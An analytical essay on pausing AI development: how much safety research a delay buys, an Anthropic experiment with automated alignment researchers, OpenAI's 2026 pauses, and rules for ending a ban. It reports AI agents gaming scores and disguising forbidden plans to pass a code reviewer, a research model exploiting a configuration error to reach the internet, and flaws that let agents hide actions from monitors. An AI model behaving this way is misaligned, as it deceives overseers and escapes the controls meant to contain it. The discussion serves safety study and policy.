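Some research takes a fixed number of years no matter how many people work on it. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't speed up any of them. If AGI is 26 years away and work on all four starts now, researchers will finish with a year to spare. Anything that brings AGI forward by two years would then leave them a year short, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

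He uses the example against researchers who say their work advances AI's abilities but advances alignment even more. He thinks they are using up scarce consecutive years to get more of the kind of work a large enough workforce could do later. Nielsen makes a similar complaint about alignment research, but Soares is much more hopeful about research that tries to understand minds and goals from first principles.

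That theoretical work is his main example of research that needs consecutive years. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of concentrated thought, and says that a field often has to train a new generation on slightly wrong ideas before somebody sees the errors. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it. Studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide up, because thousands of people can observe them at the same time.

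One reader objected that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be the hardest kinds of work to divide. Engineers can divide their work much better, the reader argued, citing the rapid technical progress of wartime. Another reader answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, though many engineers could help once somebody does. A third asked whether building AGI also takes consecutive years. If it does, research that only adds to the shareable part of building AGI wouldn't bring it much closer, and Soares's complaint would be weaker.

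More people can also help with theory in a way the example leaves out. If success depends on one person having an unusually good idea, a hundred people trying different ideas are more likely to include that person than ten are. Each attempt may still take years, but many attempts can happen at the same time.

If Soares is even roughly right, safety progress is nothing like a constant 10% a year. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and the longest piece of theory will take 25. A four-year delay would achieve nothing because the theory would still be unfinished, but a five-year delay would be enough. In the fourth year, a government would see no fall in the risk and might reasonably conclude that the delay wasn't working. It would also see no fall if its researchers were making no progress, so the possibility of a late breakthrough can't justify waiting forever.

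### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares working on a danger long before it arrives to looking at something far away with poor eyesight. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks that specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

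Other work is worth more when people do it early. Researchers should find out as soon as possible if their field is heading in the wrong direction, and those who train early have longer to use the training. Ord thinks an hour of early recruitment could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. He also includes research that has to happen in stages, which he compares to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. He is least sure about this last kind, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. That is far less than Soares's 25 years, though product design is probably a poor guide to inventing a science.

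When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave AI an even chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave it the same chance by 2050. He therefore recommended spending most of the next decade on recruitment, training and choosing a direction, then putting more effort into direct research. That decade is over, so by his schedule more effort should now go into direct research.

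Distant dangers become easier to see as they get closer. Superintelligence was getting closer in 2014, but a long pause that froze AI at its present level would stop that. In the ninth year, researchers might know hardly more about the eventual design of superintelligence than in the first. Nine years to recruit, train and work on theory would be valuable, but their experiments could still turn out to be on the wrong kind of system.

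Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that because nobody knows when each danger will arrive, it is better, other things being equal, to work early and on the dangers that might come early. The same applies to a pause, which may end sooner than its supporters plan. If there is a 20% chance that it will collapse within two years, work scheduled for its eighth year has at least a 20% chance of coming too late.

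### A short pause late or a long pause early

Bostrom divides the time before AGI is launched into two periods, one before anyone can build it and one when somebody could launch it but holds back. In the first, he expects moderate safety progress, because researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory but can't test their methods on AGI itself. In the second, he expects a "safety windfall", because researchers can examine the system in a restricted environment, raise its abilities slowly while they look for faults, and use it to help with the research.

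He thinks progress would be fastest for weeks or months, then stay fast for perhaps another year. By then researchers would have solved the easiest problems, and progress would fall back to about its earlier rate for several years. After that it would become very slow, because the remaining work would be fundamental science or entirely new designs.

His model finds the risk at launch by multiplying together the reductions from each stage. The numbers here are invented for illustration. In this example, the risk starts at 50%, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. For the next three months it falls at a rate that would remove 90% of it in a full year, and over the following year it halves. It then falls by 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that. The last column shows the risk if there is no windfall and it keeps falling by 10% a year.

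| Plan | Years until launch | Risk at launch with the windfall | Risk at launch without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as soon as AGI exists | 5 | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Pause for 15 months before AGI exists | 6.25 | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Pause for 15 months once AGI exists | 6.25 | 8.3% | 25.9% |
| Pause for 6.25 years once AGI exists | 11.25 | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Reach AGI in two years, then pause for 15 months | 3.25 | 11.4% | 35.5% |

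With the windfall, a 15-month pause reduces risk by about 21 percentage points if it comes late and by less than four if it comes early. An early pause would have to last about 12 years to achieve the same reduction. Extending the late pause by another five years removes only 3.4 more points, and about 12% of the people now alive would die during those years at the death rate Bostrom uses, so he favours a late pause of months or a few years. Someone whose only reason against waiting was a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would also wait through the years when risk falls more slowly.

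Bostrom also finds that it can be worth hurrying to reach AGI, so that researchers get the windfall sooner, and then pausing before launch. He summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the bottom row, reaching AGI three years early and then pausing leads to a launch that is both earlier and much safer than launching after five years without a pause.

Without the windfall, this strategy is the worst in the table, because hurrying only gives up three years of useful research. A pause would also reduce the risk by the same amount whether it came early or late, so there is a good argument for pausing early, before anyone has a dangerous system that could escape or be stolen.

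Soares doesn't expect people to have much time once they are close to AGI. Several groups may make the same discovery around the same time, companies may have published the crucial ideas before thinking to keep them secret, and excited people will find reasons to go ahead. He grants for the sake of argument that many more researchers might turn to alignment at that point, but says this would help only if little of the remaining work had to be done in sequence over years. If the field lacked the right theory, a thousand newcomers with access to the system might describe its behaviour very well and still not know how to make it safe. People in that situation would need a long pause and would have the most reason to start it early.

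One commenter on Soares's post thought the most important period was between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and strong superintelligence arriving. He guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. His view supports Bostrom's choice of when to pause, but the benefit he estimated is far smaller than the windfall in the table.

The events of 2026 partly fit the idea of a windfall. OpenAI could repair its long-running model only after staff had begun to use it, but people could see and survive that model's failures. Nobody knows whether access to a superintelligence would help as much with a fault it was trying to hide.

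### An experiment with automated researchers

If AI agents can do alignment research, a shortage of human researchers may not matter for much longer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models: flattery, deception, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how people measure success), inventing facts, concealing uncertainty, social bias, violating privacy, giving in to disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

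Five agents worked on each problem at once, for up to 48 hours. After a survey of the existing research, each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It then posted the result for the other four to read and tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Another AI system read their code to enforce this.

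A method's score depended on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. If a model answered honestly 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the method had closed 75% of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the overall score was their geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 40% and 20% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, while one that closed 80% on two tests and nothing on the third would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

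Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every problem, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

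For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, with an average of two and a half, and had written a paper on one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the experimenters then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average.

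The comparison was unfair to the humans, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as fair. The humans couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Scoring by geometric mean also put the humans at a disadvantage, because an idea that failed on one test scored zero overall, and its author had no chance to fix it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero.

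Anthropic's headline comparison for deception overstates the difference between the agents and the humans. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure averages six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure uses only the best method from each run. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the experimenters paid the humans $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of training the models, while paying one researcher for eight hours would cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues imagine humans choosing the problem and the tests, agents finding promising methods, and humans refining them.

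Giving the agents a human idea to start with made no measurable difference in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own. All of the agents had read the same research by humans, however, so this doesn't show that they could manage without human ideas. They mostly improved on known techniques. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, an approach that builds on published work. Sharing results may also have helped. When the experimenters stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the share of the gap they closed on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this compares only one run of each kind.

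The experimenters also had a weaker model help align a stronger one, which is closer to what developers hope for. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. But Sonnet was trying to improve the score on the same audit used for the comparison, and that audit covered only the ten problems, while training for a real product has to deal with many others.

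A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none became a reported method. The agents often described the cheating in their written reasoning, so a model that hid its reasoning better could be much harder to catch.

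Wen and colleagues had already found that agents outperformed humans on another clearly defined problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Together, the experiments suggest that researchers with a good test may need days instead of years to find a method that improves the score. But the August experiment depended on fast trials. At half an hour each, 150 trials take 75 hours, or 15 hours if five run at once. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for three days, the same 150 trials would take 450 days, or 90 with five at once. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than ability, because feedback on ability is easier to get. They also didn't check whether their improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most.

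### Whether AI speeds up safety as much as capability

Researchers can usually measure whether they have made a model more capable. But they can't test alignment by putting a dangerous system in charge of something important, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that relying on these substitutes is a serious problem for automated research even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it.

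One plan is for each generation of AI agents to help show that the next one is safe. Some of the tasks are crisp, such as writing the code for an experiment, and experts can agree on whether an agent has done them correctly. Others are fuzzy, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much larger one. Human judgement is systematically wrong on the hardest fuzzy tasks, so agents that learn from human approval will make mistakes that humans tend to miss. These agents could then produce a safety assessment that is persuasive but badly wrong.

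Human scientists make such mistakes too. Many 19th-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but they eventually changed their minds after further experiments. With a superintelligence, researchers might discover the mistake only when they launch it. Agents also make errors that a human reviewer may not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell that it is taking a test. Because many agents are copies of the same model, they may all make the same error.

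In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests using agents' strengths to address this problem. Agents would do a huge amount of experimental work on the methods people use to evaluate research, including ways to detect scheming and to see what is happening inside a model. If that succeeded, humans could trust agents with more of the fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues agree that better supervision is a leading option, but point out that existing proposals have no good way to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.

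How much this matters depends on how quickly AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away at the pace of human researchers, and agents then make all research ten times as fast. The system arrives in one year, but safety researchers have done ten years' worth of work by then, just as they would have without the agents. If the agents make safety research only four times as fast, while other research is still ten times as fast, safety researchers do only four years' worth of work in that year. To make up the other six, people would have to stop capability research for a year and a half while the agents continued safety research.

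If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, how people divide the agents' work between the two can matter more than how much time they have. Suppose 10% of the work goes to safety and 90% to capability, and a dangerous system is four years away. If companies raise the safety share to 20%, capability research loses a ninth of its workforce, so the system arrives six months later. Over those four and a half years, safety gets 2.25 times as much work as it would have gotten in the original four. To get the same amount with a 10% share, people would have to delay the system by five years.

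This calculation assumes that twice as much work produces twice as much progress. That is plausible for the problems in Anthropic's experiment, where agents can try hundreds of methods at once. It is much less plausible for Soares's long pieces of theory, although an agent that thinks faster than a person might finish those sooner too. Agents also can't shorten the time humans need to understand the results, unless humans are willing to stop checking them.

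Ryan Greenblatt also thinks effort makes an enormous difference. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, A to E, for progressively less favourable circumstances. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, where political will is greatest, and at 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone is working on the problem and the priority is to build political will. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company, with limited computing power, tries to get as much useful research as it can out of the company's AI systems and prepares to hand the work over to systems that are plausibly safe. Greenblatt thinks people should mostly work on making Plans C and D succeed, which depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

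These figures are Greenblatt's judgement, and no experiment could confirm them. He also guesses that a well-timed five-year pause would halve the risk. At that rate, reducing it from 75% to 7% would take about 17 years. This comparison with a pause is rough, since a world with that much political will would presumably delay AI as well as spend more on safety. Even so, he evidently expects far more from a determined effort than from a few extra years in which companies carry on as they are.

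### Signs that the time is being wasted

A government can't observe the rate of safety progress directly, and counting publications won't measure it. The agents in Anthropic's experiment described 1,601 methods in short papers, each with at least five references, and a company could easily produce far more. If the number of papers keeps rising while models deceive or disobey people as often as before, the research isn't yet reducing the danger.

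Measuring those failures over several years is hard because old tests become too easy as models improve. Researchers then have to write new tests, and they can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the test. They can partly solve this by keeping the old models and running every new test on them. They should also keep some tests secret. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's score on one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

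A method that works on one model and fails on the next is also a bad sign. A delay lowers transition risk only if what researchers learn still applies to the system that somebody eventually launches. If they have to find a new fix for deception with every generation, ten years of fixes for weaker models may help very little. Trying a method on a larger model, as Chen and colleagues did, is a useful early check. A better one would be to record a prediction of how well the method will work on the next generation, then test that prediction.

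Companies may also move their safety staff to other work. People who know how to make a superintelligence safer are often good at making a chatbot more pleasant to use, and the chatbot earns money now. Bostrom worries that badly designed rules could similarly divert researchers to paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers. A company could keep the same number of people in its safety department and still do much less of the research that the delay was for. Inspectors would need to know what those people worked on and how much computing power they actually received, because after the Superalignment team's experience, a promise of 20% should not be enough.

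## Setting the conditions that end a delay

A government that pauses AI development has to decide when to let it start again. If it paused because nobody had solved alignment, its rule for ending the pause is a criterion for having solved alignment, and a badly written rule could end the pause too early or never end it. The government could set a date, wait for certain test results, require scientists and the public to agree, or leave the decision to the developers. The pauses of 2026 ended by the developers' decision.

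### Ending on a fixed date

The simplest rule is to end the delay on a set date. Everyone knows when the pause will end, and a company can't end it early with a flattering safety report. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei also gave a length of time in September 2026, when he called for "an extra year or two."

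A pause with a fixed end date ends whether or not the research has worked. Suppose the transition risk is 20% and the pause lasts two years. If research halves the risk every year, the risk at launch is 5%. If it removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk at launch is 16%, and if it achieves nothing, 20%. A government that would accept 5% but not 16% needs to know how far the risk has fallen, which a fixed end date doesn't show.

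An end date may not hold, either. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which grew into a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. The main effect of an end date is that supporters of a ban have to win a new vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to lift it.

### Letting test results decide

Bostrom adds safety tests to his model of a pause that begins once somebody has built AGI. The developers think their system's probability of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so their average estimate is 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. The developers test the system each time this work has cut the remaining risk by another 20%. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

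After every test, the developers decide whether to launch or keep working. Bostrom calculates numerically that in most of his scenarios the best policy is a short wait, typically no more than a year or two for a system that began fairly safe, and longer for one that began dangerous.

The table applies his assumptions to developers who update their estimate after each result. The figures are illustrations, not results from his paper.

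| 20% cuts in risk so far | Estimated risk without tests | If the system passed every test | If it failed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| 3 | 26% | 8.5% | 47% |
| 11 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 8.3% |

After a single failure, the developers should be more worried than they were at the start, even though their work has made the system safer, because the failure means it was probably one of the bad ones. A system that passes every test gets below 1% after 11 cuts, compared with 18 for a system that is never tested.

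Developers who run tests can always ignore the results and launch on the date they would have chosen without them. So if testing takes no time or resources, the best policy that responds to tests is at least as good as the best fixed delay, and it is better whenever some result would change the decision. Suppose the developers make three cuts, launch if the system has passed all three tests, and otherwise make three more cuts before launching. On average they launch after 4.7 cuts, at a risk of 14.9%. If they always launched after 4.7 cuts, the risk would be 17.5%. Testing lowers the risk because the developers spend the extra time on the systems that are more likely to need it.

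That is a modest improvement, and the gains Bostrom himself finds from testing are also small, partly because he assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at telling fairly safe ones apart. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. If the developers initially thought the two risks equally likely, they would be only 53% sure after one pass that the risk was 10%. Later tests are even less informative, because safety work has by then lowered both risks so much that either system would nearly always pass. Even if the system passed every test forever, the developers would be only about 61% sure that its risk had started at 10% rather than 20%.

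A government with a 15% limit therefore couldn't rely on these tests to determine whether a system was above or below it. The model reaches 0.8% largely because the developers in the model know that each round of safety work removes exactly a fifth of the risk, and nobody has comparable knowledge about real safety research. The model also treats every pass as new evidence, which would be a mistake if the system could recognise tests.

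Bostrom points out that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans based on the results. A company that has promised investors a spring launch may not be.

### Waiting for scientists and the public to agree

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Governments would keep the ban until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The requirement for scientific consensus resembles OpenAI's 2023 footnote about convincing the machine learning and safety community. Requiring public support is new, and it makes sense because the public would share the danger.

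The Statement is one sentence long and specifies neither a judge nor a probability. Suppose "broad consensus" means that 90% of researchers agree. If 15% would reject any evidence anyone could gather before a launch, the ban is permanent, even if the other 85% are right. If the threshold is 60%, the ban could end while 40% of researchers still expected a disaster. Researchers could also agree that a system was "safe" while one meant a risk of 5% and another meant one in a million.

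Yudkowsky and Soares want a global treaty against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, their treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition, which would leave the decision about when to end the delay largely to people who haven't been born.

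Opponents of open-ended pauses have argued since 2023 that such a pause could easily become permanent. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof might wait decades or even centuries. As computing power accumulated, ending the pause would look more frightening every year. People who disliked AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would also defend the pause. One of these opponents estimated a 10–50% chance that society will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no set end date.

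They also expect a long ban to become oppressive. In 2023, the computation that might eventually be enough to train a human-level system cost about $1 million, and the price was falling. Once training is that cheap, enforcing a ban could require something like a world government that monitors everyone's computer use.

Supporters of a pause reply that voters and governments would almost certainly abandon the ban before accepting that much surveillance, and that a pause can do most of its good without lasting forever. This is a fair answer to the fear of tyranny, but it means the ban might collapse before anyone had met its condition. A better reply is that if experts conclude a particular kind of system is safe, governments can permit that kind and keep the rest of the ban.

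In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. By contrast, a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1958 led to the 1963 treaty against testing above ground, which is still in force. The biologists could start again quickly because they could begin with the least dangerous experiments and keep them inside a laboratory. Governments could do the same with AI systems up to a point, but the biologists faced nothing equivalent to the last step, to a system that nobody could contain.

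If researchers never learn to build superintelligence safely, a permanent ban has done what its supporters wanted. But a ban could also continue after the risk has fallen below the limit people agreed to accept, because nobody has the authority to say so. The conditions for ending a ban should guard against this failure.

### Leaving the decision to the developer

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026.

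| What OpenAI held back | What it wanted first | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Work with its model Astra that fell short of new security requirements, from 7 August | Meeting the requirements | By 18 August some had resumed, but a significant amount had not |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | Resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | "More evidence of alignment" | Restarted on 28 August |
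| Training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | Stronger safeguards | Resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting its safety standards | Still on hold in mid-November |

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause development once a model reached the "Critical" level of danger, and this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Critical in cybersecurity means a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

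OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's work that summer. Engineers put stronger barriers around any code a model wrote and cut riskier work off from the internet. A new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must either establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm or pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the secure environments, which is a sensible way to use a pause.

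An engineer can check whether a piece of work meets the new security requirements, although the engineers who checked worked for OpenAI. "More evidence of alignment" is much harder to check. OpenAI didn't specify in its post how much more evidence it needed, and it restarted the run ten days later. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met this condition.

OpenAI published one measurable result when it released Astra in September. The result comes from a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but the strength of a zero score as evidence depends on the number of runs. A score like this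 can end a pause only if the developer set the passing mark and the number of runs before the test.

Later that month another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's reasons for resuming. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and the agents had found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It said it had not found "a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity".

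A route that took some effort, or that the monitors would notice, could still exist. OpenAI's stated reasons also concern only containment. It repaired the environment the model had escaped, but did not claim that the model had become less likely to try to escape. That may be enough for a model that people can contain, but not for a superintelligence.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research described several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

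Separate searches like these could provide a much better condition for ending a pause. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and another finds eight, but only two are on both lists. The first team found a quarter of the second team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 40, and both teams missed 24 of them. If seven were on both lists, the total would be about 11, and the teams would have found nearly all of them. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, but a developer could at least commit in advance to using it.

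The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's tests had found less honest than its predecessor, lasted longer than any of the training pauses. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions like this one, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. But without a published passing score, outsiders can't tell how honest the model would have to become.

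Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that the company weakened this language in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is reasonable in one respect, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a reckless one launch first. But it makes a pause depend on how close the rivals are rather than on whether the system is safe, so under this policy no company in a close race would have to stop.

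Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

No developer appears to have ended a pause in 2026 by meeting a numerical criterion it had published beforehand. The companies may still have made good decisions, but everyone else had to trust that they did.

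OpenAI has since asked for common standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on 22 November for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed defining the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model.

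Perplexity could measure whether a system has reached a threshold, but not whether it is safe to go further. To judge safety, OpenAI would look first at monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI gives no figure for either measure and accepts that applying the standards will take judgement. Still, a shared rule would remove the main excuse for not pausing, which is that rivals won't pause. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, so it accepts, at least in principle, that the condition might never be met.

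### A rule that somebody could apply

A government that wanted a usable rule for lifting a ban on superintelligence could write something like this, with numbers chosen here only as examples:

> Nobody may train or release a superintelligence until an independent panel estimates that all such systems together have less than a 1% chance of killing a billion people, or permanently taking power from humanity, within ten years. The estimate must account for accidents, theft, misuse and the chance that the panel's analysis is wrong.

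The panel would decide twice about each system. It would decide before training because a dangerous system might escape during training, as the events of 2026 suggest, and again before release because much of the evidence about the system would exist only after training.

Governments would appoint nine panel members before any developer applied, and exclude anyone with a financial interest in the result. The panel would drop the highest and lowest risk estimates and average the other seven. Suppose eight members put the risk at 0.5% and one puts it at 50%. A plain average would be 6%, so one member could block every launch. The trimmed average is 0.5%, and the system passes. If two members say 50%, the trimmed average is 7.6%, and the system fails.

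As evidence, the developer would submit a safety case, and someone outside the company would write the case against it. Two separate teams would look for ways to escape or to defeat the safeguards, and would estimate how many they had both missed. The monitors would have to catch all 300 planted attempts at bad behaviour. The panel would publish the passing marks before the tests. Meeting them would be necessary but not sufficient, because the panel would still have to estimate the risk from faults that no test could reveal.

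Now suppose a developer applies to release a system. The panel's analysis puts the risk at 0.2%, but it is only 90% sure of that analysis, and thinks the risk would be 20% if the analysis were wrong. The total is

(0.9 × 0.2%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.2%,

so the system fails. The ban stays in place, and the panel publishes its estimate together with the evidence that would do most to lower it. Here that would be evidence that the analysis is sound.

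The developer can apply again after a year, but the panel has to count the earlier results along with the new ones. Otherwise, a developer could eventually get a dangerous system approved by reapplying. If each fresh review had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of five reviews would pass it is 41%.

Two years later, outside researchers have reproduced the main findings. The panel is now 97% sure of its analysis, which puts the risk at 0.1%, so the total is

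(0.97 × 0.1%) + (0.03 × 20%) = 0.7%.

The developer may release the system under the conditions that the panel examined. Because the limit covers everyone, the release leaves 0.3 percentage points for all other developers over the same ten years, and a rival whose system adds another 0.7 points has to wait or make it safer. If the monitors later miss a serious breach, the developer has to withdraw the system while that is still possible, and apply again.

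If no system has passed after ten years, legislatures have to debate the 1% limit and vote on whether to change it. The ban continues unless they change the limit, but its supporters have to defend it in public.
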